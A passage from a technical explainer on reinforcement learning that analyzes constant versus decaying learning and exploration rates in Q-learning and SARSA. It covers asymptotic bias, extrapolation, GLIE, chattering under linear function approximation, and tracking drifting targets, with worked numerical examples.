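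| Asymptotic bias | How far the long-run average is from the correct value | Never goes away | Smaller, at a rate that depends on whether best actions tie |

The coin-flipping agent has no bias, because taking averages on both sides of its update shows that its long-run average estimate must equal m. The same argument works for any linear problem with independent samples, where each update is a fixed linear function of the estimates plus memoryless noise. Q-learning breaks both conditions, because its update takes a maximum, which is not linear, and its samples are not independent when the agent moves from state to state.

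### Why averaging leaves a bias

Averaging a fluctuating estimate over time reduces the fluctuation. Zhang and Xie analyze the tail average, which discards the first part of a run and averages the rest. Its variance after k steps is proportional to 1/k, so it approaches zero as the run gets longer. In a simulation of a different problem, reported in *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2024), the raw estimates were very noisy, while their averages were much closer to the solution.

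Averaging the estimates cannot remove the bias, because the average converges to the mean of the stationary distribution, which differs from the correct values. One cause of the bias is that the agent gathers its data in sequence. *Sharp Gaussian Approximation for Q-Learning* (2026) gives an example with two states and a single action, so the maximum over actions has no effect. The agent earns 0 in state A and 1 in state B. It moves from A to B with probability 0.2 and from B to A with probability 0.3, and otherwise stays where it is. With a discount factor of 0.8, the correct values are 1.333 for A and 3 for B.

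Moving from A to B is a lucky outcome, so the agent raises its estimate for A, and it cannot correct this until it returns to A. Staying in A is a slightly unlucky outcome, so the agent lowers the estimate, but it corrects the error at the next step. Overestimates therefore last longer, and the estimate for A is too high on average. The reverse holds for B, where leaving is the unlucky outcome, so its estimate is too low on average.

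Because this problem is linear, the long-run averages under a constant learning rate follow exactly from four linear equations:

| Learning rate | Average estimate for A | Average estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.378 | 2.985 |
| 0.1 | 1.356 | 2.992 |
| 0.01 | 1.336 | 2.999 |
| Correct value | 1.333 | 3.000 |

If the agent instead drew its state at random for every update, with the same overall frequencies, both averages would be exactly right at any learning rate small enough to keep the estimates stable. *Sharp Gaussian Approximation for Q-Learning* applies shrinking learning rates to the example, and the bias disappears as the rates fall. Lauand and Meyn found the same kind of bias when learning rates decay too slowly.

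Nonlinear updates also cause bias. *The Collusion of Memory and Nonlinearity in Stochastic Approximation With Constant Stepsize* (2024) covers smooth nonlinear problems and splits the part of the bias proportional to α into three pieces. One comes from sequential data, one from the curvature of the update, and one arises only when both are present.

The maximum in Q-learning's update has a corner where the two highest estimates are equal, and whether this matters depends on the correct values. Suppose that every state has a unique best action, whose correct value exceeds the next best by at least 0.2. As long as every estimate is within 0.1 of its correct value, the best action has the highest estimate, so the maximum returns that entry and the update is linear. Zhang and Xie used this to prove that the bias equals α times a fixed vector, plus a remainder of roughly order α². With independent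 data the fixed vector is zero, but the remainder stays because the estimates are occasionally wrong enough to rank the wrong action highest.

Zhang and Xie proved a central limit theorem: the average of a long run of estimates is approximately normally distributed, which in principle allows a confidence interval from a single run. *Online Statistical Inference of Constant Sample-averaged Q-Learning* (2026) has a similar theorem for learners that average a fixed number of samples per update. But the normal distribution is centered on the biased mean. In the two-state example at α = 0.1, the interval for A would narrow around 1.356 as the run continued and eventually exclude the correct value.

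Shrinking learning rates avoid this bias. *Central Limit Theorems for Asynchronous Averaged Q-Learning* (2025) proves a central limit theorem centered on the correct values, for learning rates that fall as a power of the number of steps. Constant rates violate two of the theorem's conditions, and rates proportional to 1/k violate another.

### When two actions are equally good

A tie between best actions makes the bias much larger. Suppose a state has two actions that lead to no future rewards, and each action's reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. With a constant learning rate, each estimate has a long-run mean of 0 and a variance of α/(2 − α). The larger of the two estimates is too high on average, because taking the maximum selects the one with the higher error.

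For two independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average of the larger one is s/√π. At α = 0.1 the standard deviation is √(1/19) = 0.229, so the average maximum is 0.129. At α = 0.01 it is 0.040. Cutting the learning rate tenfold reduces the average maximum only by a factor of 3.2, because the standard deviation is approximately proportional to √α.

This excess spreads to other estimates in the table. An action that leads to this state is updated toward γ times the maximum, so with γ = 0.9 its own estimate would be about 0.12 too high at α = 0.1. The excess is larger if the agent keeps returning to the same state. Suppose that both actions lead straight back to it and that the agent picks between them at random. The maximum still exceeds the average of the two estimates by about 0.13, but every update now moves an estimate toward γ times that maximum. Their long-run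 average b therefore satisfies b = 0.9 × (b + 0.13), which gives about 1.2, although both actions are worth 0.

Zhang and Xie (2026), in *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation*, proved that this also happens to Q-learners in general. If at least one state has two or more best actions and the evidence for every state–action pair is noisy, the bias is √α times a fixed nonzero vector, plus smaller terms. The squared bias is then of the same order as the variance. The noise condition is sufficient, but Zhang and Xie leave open exactly when it is necessary. They also showed that when every state has a single best action, the estimates are approximately normal around the correct values, with a spread proportional to √α. This holds for a single table after finitely many steps as well as in the long run.

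Near-ties behave like exact ties until the learning rate is small enough to separate the actions' estimated values. This matters because exact ties may be rare outside games and symmetrical puzzles. In the table below, the better action is worth 0 and the worse one −0.05, again with a reward variance of 1.

| Learning rate | Spread of each estimate | Average excess of the maximum, exact tie | Average excess of the maximum, gap of 0.05 | Time during which the worse action has the higher estimate |
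|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.229 | 0.129 | 0.106 | 44% |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 31% |
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.0008 | 6% |

At α = 0.1 the gap between the best two actions hardly matters. The excess almost vanishes only at α = 0.001, when the spread is less than half the gap. Zhang and Xie's result that the bias is proportional to α for a unique best action therefore applies only below some learning rate, which can be very low when the gap is small.

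### Extrapolating from two learning rates

If the bias is proportional to the learning rate, two runs are enough to estimate it and subtract it. This is Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, a technique from numerical analysis. The designer runs Q-learning at rates α and 2α, takes the tail average of each run, and computes

2 × (average at α) − (average at 2α)

The run at 2α has twice the bias of the run at α, so subtracting its estimate from twice the estimate at α cancels the bias and leaves only terms of roughly order α². For state A in the two-state example, this gives 2 × 1.3555 − 1.3781 = 1.3329, which is 0.0004 too low, while the run at α = 0.1 was 0.022 too high. For state B, the error falls from 0.008 to 0.002.

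Zhang and Xie tested this in 2024 on two grid worlds, a row of three squares and a four-by-four grid on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. They used a discount factor of 0.9, actions chosen uniformly at random, starting values 10 too high in every entry, and learning rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Larger rates converged faster but levelled off at a higher error, roughly proportional to the rate, and extrapolation lowered that final error. Two decaying schedules, 1/k^0.75 and the rescaled 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k), were much slower at first, especially on the larger grid. Starting every entry so far off favors methods that quickly discard their starting values, so the comparison is more informative about the early part of a run than about its end.

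They saw the same pattern in a random problem with 20 states, five actions and a discount factor of 0.5, where the agent stored its estimates as combinations of ten features instead of in a table. They conjecture that their theorems extend to this case, but have not proved it.

Combining runs at more learning rates can remove more of the bias. *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes* (2022) proves that in linear problems with sequential data the bias is an infinite series in powers of α, so each extra run can cancel another term. That work relies on the restrictive assumption that the data look statistically the same when run backwards. Levin, Naumov and Samsonov (2025) dropped this assumption in *High-Order Error Bounds for Markovian LSA with Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* and proved that the main part of the extrapolated estimate's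 error scales with the smallest variance that averaging can achieve.

Levin and colleagues also simulated a two-state linear problem 400 times for runs of different lengths n, with learning rates of n^(−β) for β between ½ and ⅚. The largest of these rates, 1/√n, gave the smallest error with extrapolation but a large bias with plain averaging. Extrapolation therefore allows a larger learning rate if the run length is known in advance.

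The usual formula fails when best actions tie, because doubling the learning rate then multiplies the bias by √2 instead of 2. In the example with two actions worth 0, the average maximum is 0.040 at α = 0.01 and 0.057 at α = 0.02. The usual formula gives 0.023, which removes less than half of the error. The correct weights for a tie are 2 + √2 and −(1 + √2), or about 3.41 and −2.41, and they leave an error of −0.0003.

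A designer who does not know the correct Q-values cannot tell whether there is a tie. Zhang and Xie's 2026 paper therefore combines three runs, at α, 2α and 4α, with weights of about 6.83, −8.24 and 2.41, which add up to 1 and cancel both a bias proportional to α and one proportional to √α. The two test problems had four states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, and each run lasted ten million steps. In the first problem one action was clearly better everywhere, and in the second the two actions were identical. The three-run formula substantially reduced the error in both. The weights for a tie could make the estimates worse in the first problem, and the standard weights helped only a little in the second.

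Weights this large can amplify noise. If the three runs used independent data and their averages had equal variances, the combination would have about 120 times the variance of a single run, compared with 5 times for the standard two-run formula. Using the same data for all the runs largely avoids this. For an agent that estimates an average reward, the tail average of the estimates is close to the plain average of the rewards at any learning rate, so all the runs share nearly the same noise, and combining them with weights that sum to 1 leaves that noise unchanged.

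Extrapolation makes only the separately computed averages more accurate, and the table that the agent uses while it learns keeps fluctuating. The largest learning rate in the combination must be small enough for the theory to apply, and each run must last long enough for the effect of its starting values to fade, which takes longest at the smallest rate.

In both papers, Zhang and Xie assume that the data come from a fixed policy. An agent that acts on its own estimates has no fixed policy, because its preferred action changes whenever another action's estimate becomes the highest. With a constant learning rate and actions of nearly equal value, this may keep happening forever. How often the agent tries each action then depends on the estimates it is trying to improve.

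## A constant exploration rate: the condition it meets and the condition it breaks

A constant exploration rate helps to meet the requirement that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often. It does not break the Robbins–Monro conditions, which concern only the learning rate. Q-learning with ε fixed at 0.1 and suitably shrinking learning rates therefore still converges to the optimal Q-values with probability one. But the agent never stops making random choices, so its behavior never becomes optimal.

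### Endless exploration with shrinking learning rates

At every visit to a state with k actions, an ε-greedy agent takes each action with a probability of at least ε/k. With two actions and ε = 0.1 this is 5%, so an agent that visits the state infinitely often also tries both actions infinitely often, whatever its estimates are. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) proved in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* that tabular Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration converges to the optimal values for any constant ε above zero, if the learning rates satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. Their version of the algorithm draws each state according to how often the current policy visits it in the long run.

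The agent must also keep returning to every state. Rokhlin (2018), in *Robbins-Monro conditions for persistent exploration learning strategies*, assumed only that some policy leads from any state to any other. Constant exploration then gives every state at least a fixed positive share of the steps. Rokhlin used this to show that learning rates based on the total number of steps also satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions for each state–action pair. An agent with constant ε therefore cannot keep trying a pair only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, as in the earlier example where the learning rates added up to just 2.

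The guaranteed share can be tiny. Suppose the agent can reach some state only by taking ten disfavored actions in a row, with two actions to choose from each time. At ε = 0.1, it succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts. The theorem still holds, but the result would take too long to reach in practice.

If the exploration rate also shrinks, its schedule must be compatible with the learning rate's. Rokhlin considers learning rates that depend on the number of visits to the current state. For these, the product of the learning rate and the smallest probability of trying any action must have an infinite sum over visits. With constant ε and k actions, each product is at least ε/k times the learning rate, so the products have an infinite sum whenever the learning rates do. But if the learning rate and the exploration rate both fall as 1/n, the products fall as 1/n² and have a finite sum, and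 the estimate of an action that stays disfavored may never reach its correct value. A learning rate of n^(−0.6) with an exploration rate of n^(−0.4) avoids the problem, because the products fall as 1/n while the squared learning rates still have a finite sum.

### SARSA and greedy behavior in the limit

Where Q-learning's update uses the best next action, SARSA, an algorithm that Gavin Rummery and Mahesan Niranjan introduced in 1994, uses the next action that the agent actually takes, a′:

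new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

SARSA is named for what each update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. It is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy it follows, including the random choices. Its estimates can therefore reach the optimal values only if its behavior becomes optimal too.

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, named a convergence condition "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. The agent must try every action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and the probability that it takes the action it rates highest must approach one. A constant exploration rate meets the first requirement but breaks the second.

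By their first theorem, SARSA with a lookup table, Robbins–Monro learning rates and a GLIE policy converges to the optimal values with probability one, and its behavior converges to an optimal policy. The proof treats SARSA as Q-learning with an extra error, equal to γ times the gap between the value of the next action taken and the highest action value in the next state. As random choices become rarer, the average of this error goes to zero, so the argument that the remaining errors shrink by the discount factor still holds.

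An exploration rate of c/n at the nth visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1, satisfies GLIE. The rate goes to zero, but the probabilities of trying any given action sum to infinity, so the agent tries every action infinitely often. With a rate of 1/n², the sum would be finite and the agent would eventually stop exploring. The c/n schedule still explores very little. With c = 0.9 and two actions, the agent makes about 13 random choices in its first million visits to a state, and about half of them pick the action it currently rates lower.

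Singh and colleagues also showed that SARSA with a constant ε and Robbins–Monro learning rates converges with probability one, but to the values of the best policy for an agent that makes a share ε of its choices at random. The update behaves as if it replaced Q-learning's maximum with a weighted average of the ranked values. If two tables differ by at most 10 in every entry, their weighted averages also differ by at most 10, so discounting shrinks the errors just as it does in Q-learning. To show that the limiting policy is the best of its kind, Singh and colleagues treated each possible ranking of the actions as a single action in a modified environment, where SARSA's limit gives the optimal values.

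Combining constant exploration with shrinking learning rates has been called "somewhat self-contradictory", because the agent keeps exploring but learns less and less from it. A constant learning rate removes this contradiction, but the estimates no longer converge to a single table. For SARSA with ε-greedy choices, *A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) proves that the distribution of the estimates converges to a unique stationary distribution for any constant learning rate up to 1. The proof compares two learners that have different tables but receive the same samples. Agents that choose their own actions would sometimes choose differently and reach different states, so the proof does not directly apply to an agent moving through its environment.

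### When exploring is dangerous

A small example shows how much the two algorithms' results can differ. An agent chooses between a safe option with a reward of 5 and a risky one that leads to a second state. In that state, one action gives a reward of 10 and the other a reward of −100, and either action ends the round. The example leaves out discounting because a round has at most two steps.

An agent that has stopped exploring always takes the action that pays 10, so the risky option is worth 10 to it. An agent with a constant ε takes the costly action with probability ε/2, so the risky option is worth

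10 × (1 − ε/2) − 100 × ε/2 = 10 − 55ε

SARSA estimates the risky option at 10 − 55ε, which is 4.5 at ε = 0.1, less than the safe option's 5. It ranks the risky option higher only when ε is below 1/11, or about 0.09. Q-learning estimates the risky option at 10 for every ε above zero, so it always ranks that option higher.

| Exploration rate | SARSA's estimate of the risky option | SARSA prefers | Q-learning prefers | SARSA's average reward | Q-learning's average reward |
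|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.45 | risky | risky | 9.43 | 9.43 |
| 0.05 | 7.25 | risky | risky | 7.19 | 7.19 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | safe | risky | 4.98 | 4.53 |
| 0.2 | −1 | safe | risky | 4.40 | −0.40 |

The average rewards are for agents that have finished learning but still explore, including in the first choice. SARSA earns at least as much as Q-learning at every exploration rate in the table. If the designer then switches exploration off, the Q-learning agent trained at ε = 0.1 overtakes the SARSA agent, earning 10 per round to its 5. Which algorithm is better therefore depends on whether the agent will keep exploring in use.

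Singh and colleagues give a three-state example in which, without exploration and with γ = 0.9, the better of two actions is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. If half of the agent's actions are exploratory, these values become 58.6 and 58.8, which reverses their order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a well-known larger case, a grid where the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. Q-learning learns that route and keeps falling off while it explores, whereas SARSA learns a longer path further from the edge.

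### The permanent price of exploring

The usual measure of this price is regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best action. Consider problems with a single state, called bandits, where an action has no consequences beyond its reward. Even when the agent has identified the best action, each step costs on average

ε × (value of the best action − average value of all actions)

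With a constant exploration rate ε, the expected reward lost to exploring at each step never falls, so regret grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) includes a case where one of K actions has a mean reward 0.5 higher than each of the others. The expected loss from exploring is then ε(K − 1)/(2K) per step. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, this is 0.045 per step, or 45,000 over a million steps.

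A shrinking exploration rate can lead to much lower regret. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) reports a result by Peter Auer and colleagues for a rate of K/(d²t) at step t, where d is a positive number smaller than the gap between the best action and the next best. With this rate, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. For two actions with a gap of 0.5 and d set to 0.4, random choices add about 38 to the regret over a million steps, compared with 25,000 at a constant ε of 0.1. The designer has to know roughly how large the gap is, because the guarantee requires d to be smaller.

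A designer who knows the length of the run can also keep ε constant within the run and choose a lower value for longer runs. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) analyzes a rate that falls roughly as the inverse cube root of the run length, so a run a thousand times longer has an exploration rate about a tenth as high. Average regret per step then goes to zero as runs get longer, although more sophisticated methods have lower regret. With the same ε for every run length, average regret stays above a fixed positive level.

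*Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) uses only constant values of ε in its experiments, although it acknowledges that a constant ε allows only a linear bound on regret. It does so because an earlier empirical comparison had found no practical advantage in shrinking ε. Logarithmic growth in regret matters most in long runs, and a poorly chosen schedule can stop exploration before the agent has found the best action.

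If the learning rate is constant too, regret has a second part that grows linearly. The estimates keep fluctuating, so a worse action sometimes has the highest estimate, and the agent loses reward on some of its greedy choices. Lowering ε does not remove this loss and may increase it.

### Rarely tried actions and old estimates

The two rates interact because the agent updates only the action it takes. In a state with k actions, each non-greedy action gets a fraction ε/k of the updates. With ε = 0.1, that is an average of one update every 20 visits if there are two actions, and one every 100 if there are ten. Because these updates are rare, the action's estimate can lag behind the agent's improving estimates of later states, even in a fixed environment.

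Suppose an action that the agent currently ranks below another leads to a state it once rated at 2 and now correctly rates at 10. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the action's correct value is 9, but its old estimate is 1.8, and the agent's preferred action is worth 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent has to try the lower-ranked action six times before its estimate rises above 5. At ε = 0.1, this takes about 120 visits to the state where the agent makes the choice if there are two actions, and about 600 if there are ten. At ε = 0.01, it takes ten times as many visits.

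The effect is also lopsided. Suppose that two actions are both worth 0, with noisy rewards and no future consequences. If the agent picks between them at random, the higher of its two estimates is on average as far above 0 as the lower one is below it. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 soon corrects an estimate that is too high, because it keeps taking that action, but it updates the lower estimate only 5% of the time. In the long run the average change in the estimates must be zero, which requires

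0.95 × average of the higher estimate + 0.05 × average of the lower estimate = 0

On average, the lower estimate is therefore 19 times as far below 0 as the higher estimate is above it. If a few of an action's rewards happen to be low, its value can stay underestimated for a long time.

Rarely tried actions also slow the convergence that Zhang and Xie proved for constant learning rates, because its speed depends on the least visited state–action pair. In an environment with four equally visited states and two actions, an agent with ε = 0.1 tries the least visited pair in 1.25% of steps. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, their bound halves about every 11,000 steps, compared with about every 110,000 at ε = 0.01. Their theorem assumes a fixed policy, so these numbers are only a guide for an ε-greedy agent. Cutting the exploration rate tenfold would require a learning rate ten times as high to keep the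 same speed, which would make the estimates noisier.

### Chattering when the agent has no table

The results so far assume a table with a separate entry for every state–action pair. In large problems, the agent instead uses function approximation, which computes the estimates from a smaller set of weights. The simplest version, linear function approximation, computes each estimate as a weighted sum of numerical features of the state and action. Updating the estimate for one pair then changes the estimates for others.

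When Q-learning stores its estimates in a table, the exploration rate affects how quickly they reach the correct values, but not what those values are. If the agent has fewer weights than state-action pairs, it usually cannot get every estimate right, and the pairs it tries most often have the most influence on the weights it learns. An ε-greedy agent abruptly changes how often it tries each pair whenever its best-rated action changes, so the weights it is moving toward can change abruptly too.

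The consequences appear even with a single weight. An agent has one state and two actions, a bad one that always pays −1 and a good one that always pays 1. It stores one weight, w, and estimates the bad action at 2w and the good one at w. After each action it changes w by α times the error, doubled for the bad action. When w is positive, the bad action has the higher estimate, so the agent mostly takes it and the poor rewards push w below zero. When w is negative, the good action has the higher estimate, and its rewards push w back up. With shrinking learning rates, w converges to 0, but the preferred action keeps switching, a behavior called chattering.

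Near w = 0, the bad action lowers the weight by about 2α and the good action raises it by about α. These changes balance only if the agent takes the good action twice as often as the bad one. It therefore takes the bad action a third of the time and earns an average of 1/3 per step, whereas an agent with ε = 0.1 that always preferred the good action would earn 0.9. The chattering stops only if ε is above 2/3. At ε = 0.8, w settles at about −0.09 and the agent still prefers the good action, but it explores so often that its average reward falls to 0.2.

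Geoffrey Gordon showed in 1996 that SARSA with linear function approximation can chatter, and in 2000 that its weights stay bounded. Gopalan and Thoppe developed a general method for predicting where such learners end up, which divides the possible weights into regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region, the average update points towards a fixed target, but its direction can change abruptly at the border. If a region contains its own target, the weights can settle there. If the updates on both sides of a border point towards it, the weights can slide along the border to a resting point where the policy chatters, flipping forever. Gopalan and Thoppe proved that under the Robbins–Monro conditions these average updates determine every possible long-run outcome, as long as the weights stay bounded, so shrinking the learning rate does not prevent chattering.

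One of their test problems had two states, two actions and two weights, and the weights could represent the optimal values exactly. They ran a linear version of DQN, a form of Q-learning that normally uses a neural network, three times from the same point close to the optimal policy. One run found the optimal policy, one settled on a worse policy, and one alternated between two worse policies. In another problem, Q-learning reliably converged to the worst of the four possible deterministic policies. Their revised article, *Does DQN Learn?* (2026), appeared in a control engineering journal.

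The exploration rate can also determine whether Q-learning has a solution to converge to. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (Lim and Lee, 2025) gives an example with one state, two actions, one weight and a discount factor of 0.99. Depending on ε, the equation the agent tries to solve has no solution, one solution or several. In another example from the paper, raising ε above about 0.1 creates a solution with the optimal policy, but Q-learning cannot converge to it.

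Much of the theory avoids these jumps by replacing the ε-greedy rule with a smooth one. A softmax policy gives each action a probability that rises gradually with its estimate, and designers often mix in a small constant ε to keep every probability above zero. *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) summarizes earlier work showing that linear SARSA converges to a single set of weights if the policy changes gently enough as the weights change. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2026) adds that exploration must still fall slowly to zero for SARSA to approach the optimal values, as GLIE also requires. The weights of linear Q-learning can grow without limit, but *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (2025) proves that they converge to a bounded set under a softmax policy with constant ε, if the policy adjusts its sharpness to the size of the weights.

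Experiments suggest that smoothing the policy helps. In *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025), linear SARSA with a softmax policy, ε = 0.1 and shrinking learning rates stopped chattering after some time. But a smooth policy does not guarantee a good one. In the one-weight example with a steep softmax policy, the weight would settle just below zero, where the agent would still take the bad action about a third of the time.

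## Why practitioners keep both rates constant: tracking a changing environment

Constant rates reduce accuracy and reward in a fixed environment, but shrinking rates usually do more harm in a changing one, because the agent learns less and less from each reward and explores less and less often. Kushner and Huang (1979), in *Asymptotic Properties of Stochastic Approximations with Constant Coefficients*, observed that engineers normally kept the learning rate above zero, partly because conditions change, although almost all the theory assumed that it shrank to zero. Their report, which became a journal article in 1981, analyzed small constant learning rates and applied the results to a target that moves over time.

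### How fast old rewards lose their weight

A learning rate of 1/n weights all past rewards equally, while a constant rate α gives each reward 1 − α times the weight of the next one. At α = 0.1, the latest seven rewards carry just over half of the weight in the estimate, no matter how many rewards the agent has received.

Suppose an action pays 0 on its first 10,000 tries and 1 from then on. After m more tries, the 1/n estimate is m/(10,000 + m), so the agent needs another 10,000 tries to halve its error and 90,000 to cut it to a tenth. At α = 0.1, each try removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the agent needs only 7 tries to halve it and 22 to cut it to a tenth. If the change came after a million tries, the 1/n learner would need another million to halve its error, and the constant-rate learner would still need 7. However, a constant rate also causes the permanent fluctuation described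 in the section on fixed environments.

### Tracking a drifting target

Many environments drift a little at every step. Suppose that the true value of an action takes a random step with mean 0 and variance τ² before each reward, and that the reward adds noise with variance σ². The tracking error is the long-run error of an estimate that follows such a moving target. The target's latest step adds τ² to the mean squared error v left over from the previous update. The new update then multiplies this total by (1 − α)² and adds fresh noise. In the long run the two effects balance:

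v = (1 − α)² × (v + τ²) + α²σ²

For small α, the solution is approximately

v = ασ²/2 + τ²/(2α)

The first term is the error from noise, which grows with the learning rate. The second is the error from lagging behind the target, which shrinks as the learning rate grows. Their sum is smallest near α = τ/σ, where it is about στ. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.01, the best learning rate and the resulting mean squared error are both about 0.01.

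| Learning rate | Error from noise | Error from lag | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0526 | 0.0004 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0499 | 0.050 |
| 1/n, after 10,000 rewards | 0.0001 | 0.3333 | 0.333 |

A rate ten times too high or too low makes the error about five times as large, but a rate off by a factor of two increases it by only about 25%. The designer therefore needs only a rough idea of how fast the target moves.

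The error of the 1/n rule is about σ²/n + τ²n/3. It is lowest after about 170 rewards, at 0.012, almost as low as with the best constant rate. It then grows without limit and reaches about 33 after a million rewards. *Non-asymptotic Error Bounds For Constant Stepsize Stochastic Approximation For Tracking Mobile Agents* (Kumar, Borkar and Shetty, 2018) describes this as a difference in time scales, in which a learner with a decreasing rate eventually becomes slower than its target and loses track of it.

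For a random walk with Gaussian steps and noise, a constant learning rate is optimal in the long run. The best estimator is the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements. Its learning rate starts high and settles at a constant, 0.00995 in this example.

The best constant rate also depends on how the target moves. If the target moves by 0.01 in the same direction at every step, the estimate lags behind by about 0.01/α, and the mean squared error is about ασ²/2 + (0.01/α)². With σ = 1, the best rate is about 0.074, seven times the best rate for the random walk, because the steps add up instead of cancelling. *Adaptive algorithm*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the general rule that the best rate is proportional to the target's typical step size for a random walk, and to its speed raised to the power ⅔ for smooth movement. It cites Benveniste,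 Metivier and Priouret (1990), *Adaptive Algorithms and Stochastic Approximations*, a textbook with a chapter on tracking.

### A general bound on the tracking error

Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proved a bound for any constant learning rate up to 1 and any path of the target, as long as each update is linear in the estimates. Over T steps, the expected squared errors add up to at most

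D²/(ακ) + αcσ²T/(κ(2 − ακ)) + W/(α²κ²)

Here D is the starting error and W is the sum of the squared changes in the target. The constant κ measures how strongly each update pulls the estimate towards the target. It is 1 for an average reward and 1 − γ for a discounted value. The factor c is 1 if the noise is independent from step to step, and larger if the noise persists. If the noise on successive steps has correlation 0.9, and the correlation falls geometrically with the number of steps between them, c is 19.

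For a target moving steadily in one direction, the last term almost exactly equals the lag calculated above. For a random walk, it is far too large. At τ = α = 0.01 it gives an error of 1 per step, while the true lag contributes about 0.005.

Tracking gets harder as the discount factor γ approaches 1, for two reasons. With the best learning rate, the bound is proportional to (1 − γ)^(−4/3), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about 22 times as large for the same movement of the target. The target also moves further, since a lasting rise of 0.01 in every reward raises a discounted value by 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and by 1 at γ = 0.99.

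Khodadadian also showed that, for Gaussian noise and a moderate amount of movement, no estimator can beat a well-chosen constant rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it sees the whole run before it answers. The factor in the proof is about 8,000 for independent noise, so the result shows how the error scales but leaves room for better methods. The application to reinforcement learning covers an agent that evaluates a given policy with a simulator that can sample every state. It does not cover Q-learning, because the maximum in the Q-learning update is not linear.

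A constant learning rate suits continual drift better than rare, large jumps. Suppose the target jumps by 1 a hundred times in a million steps, with a noise variance of 1. The best constant rate is 0.01, and its squared errors add up to about 10,000. An agent that knew when the jumps occurred could restart a plain average after each one, for a total of about 1,000. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) studies agents that have to detect the jumps themselves. With S jumps in T steps and a noise variance of σ², their total squared error must grow at least in proportion to σ²S × log(T/S), and a method that tests for changes and restarts comes close to this. If the number of jumps is proportional to the length of the run, the total error of every method grows linearly.

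### Noticing that a discarded action has improved

A constant learning rate helps only with actions that the agent still tries. Suppose action A always pays 0.5, and action B pays 0 for 10,000 steps and 1 afterwards. At the time of the change, the agent correctly prefers A. How long it takes to switch to B depends on both rates:

| Learning rate | Exploration rate | Steps from the change until the agent prefers B |
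|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | about 140 |
| 1/n, counting tries of the action | 0.1 | about 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1/n, counting steps | about 12 billion |
| 0.1 | 0 after step 10,000 | never |

The agent needs seven tries of B at a learning rate of 0.1. At ε = 0.1 it tries B once every 20 steps on average. With an exploration rate of 1/n, which meets the GLIE condition, it still tries B infinitely often, but by then the tries are too far apart for the guarantee to have any practical value.

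An agent exploring at ε = 0.1 loses 0.025 in reward per step in this example, or 250 over the first 10,000 steps. An agent that had stopped exploring would lose the same amount in the first 500 steps after the change and would keep losing 0.5 per step.

The rewards in this example are not noisy, so one try reveals an action's current value, but the agent still has to keep checking. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Xiaojin Zhang, 2026) works out how much checking is necessary when the agent knows a limit V on the total change over the run. The agent tries every action once and discards any whose reward is more than 2V below the best, because it can never catch up. It then divides the rest of the run into intervals, tries each remaining action once at the start of each, and uses the best one until the next. With ten actions, a million steps and V = 1, each interval lasts about 2,200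 steps, so less than 0.5% of the steps are checks. Discarding actions permanently is safe only if the limit on change is correct.

### Regret in a changing environment

In a changing environment, regret compares the agent with an oracle that always takes the action that is best at that moment. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) limits how much the environment can change by a variation budget V. The largest change in any action's average reward at each step, summed over the run, can be at most V. With K actions and T steps, the lowest regret that an algorithm can guarantee is of order (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to a factor logarithmic in K.

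Their proof divides the run into batches of equal length and, in each batch, makes one randomly chosen action slightly better than the rest. If the advantage is about √(K/length), the agent cannot reliably find the better action before the batch ends, so it loses about that much reward per step. The advantage must be smaller in longer batches, and shorter batches use up the variation budget faster. The worst batch length for the agent is about K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3), which gives the bound.

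The result gives a reason to accept a constant exploration rate. If V stays fixed as T grows, the best algorithms' average regret per step goes to zero, while that of an agent with a constant ε does not. But if the environment keeps changing at a steady pace, V grows in proportion to T, and so does every algorithm's worst-case regret. Badly chosen constant rates still cause more regret than necessary, but no schedule could make the worst-case regret sublinear.

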